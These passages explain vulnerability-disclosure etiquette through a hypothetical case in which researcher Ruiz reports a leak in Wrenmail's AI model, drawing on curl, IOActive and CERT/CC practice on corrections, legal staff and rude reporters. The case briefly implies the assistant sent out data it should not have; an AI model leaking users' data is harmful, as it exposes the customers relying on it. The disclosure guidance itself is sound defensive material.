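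The sentence about the filter shows how a company can disagree without quarrelling. Munro advises companies to explain clearly any mitigating factors they think the researcher missed. Wrenmail gives its own number and the conditions behind it, so Ruiz can repeat the test. The company doesn't call her result exaggerated, because it was correct for the settings she used.

A company that rejects a report outright should also give its reasons. The curl team tells the reporter why it rejected a report and eventually publishes every report it receives, valid or not, which lets outsiders judge whether the team was fair. Researchers who send rude reports to curl should expect other people to read them.

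Practitioners disagree about what role lawyers and publicity staff should have in disclosure. IOActive says never to put lawyers or marketers in charge of it, and Munro wants publicity staff kept out of the first discussions. Beardsley and Larson consider it prudent and routine to involve lawyers, who can check what the company must tell its customers or a regulator. CERT/CC suggests using communications staff to plan the process, since those staff can't review every case. These positions are compatible if a security engineer writes to the researcher, while the lawyers and publicity staff review only the public statement.

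If either side gets a fact wrong, it should correct the original page and note the earlier claim and the date of the change. Suppose Wrenmail finds the same flaw in an older version of the assistant that some customers still use. If it changed its statement without noting the correction, customers who read the statement in May would still believe they were safe. CERT/CC likewise warns against silent fixes, because people are less likely to install an update if they don't know it repairs a vulnerability. Wrenmail's customers have nothing to install, but they may still need to check what the assistant sent.

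IOActive's first law is that "the vulnerability reporter is always right", even if the reporter is insulting. Reporters are sometimes wrong about the facts, as curl's record of invalid reports shows, but the law is sensible for dealing with rude reporters, because a company that refuses to deal with an unpleasant person still has the flaw. If Ruiz had published the condescending opening, Wrenmail should still have credited her, answered the part about the leak and ignored the part about its engineers.
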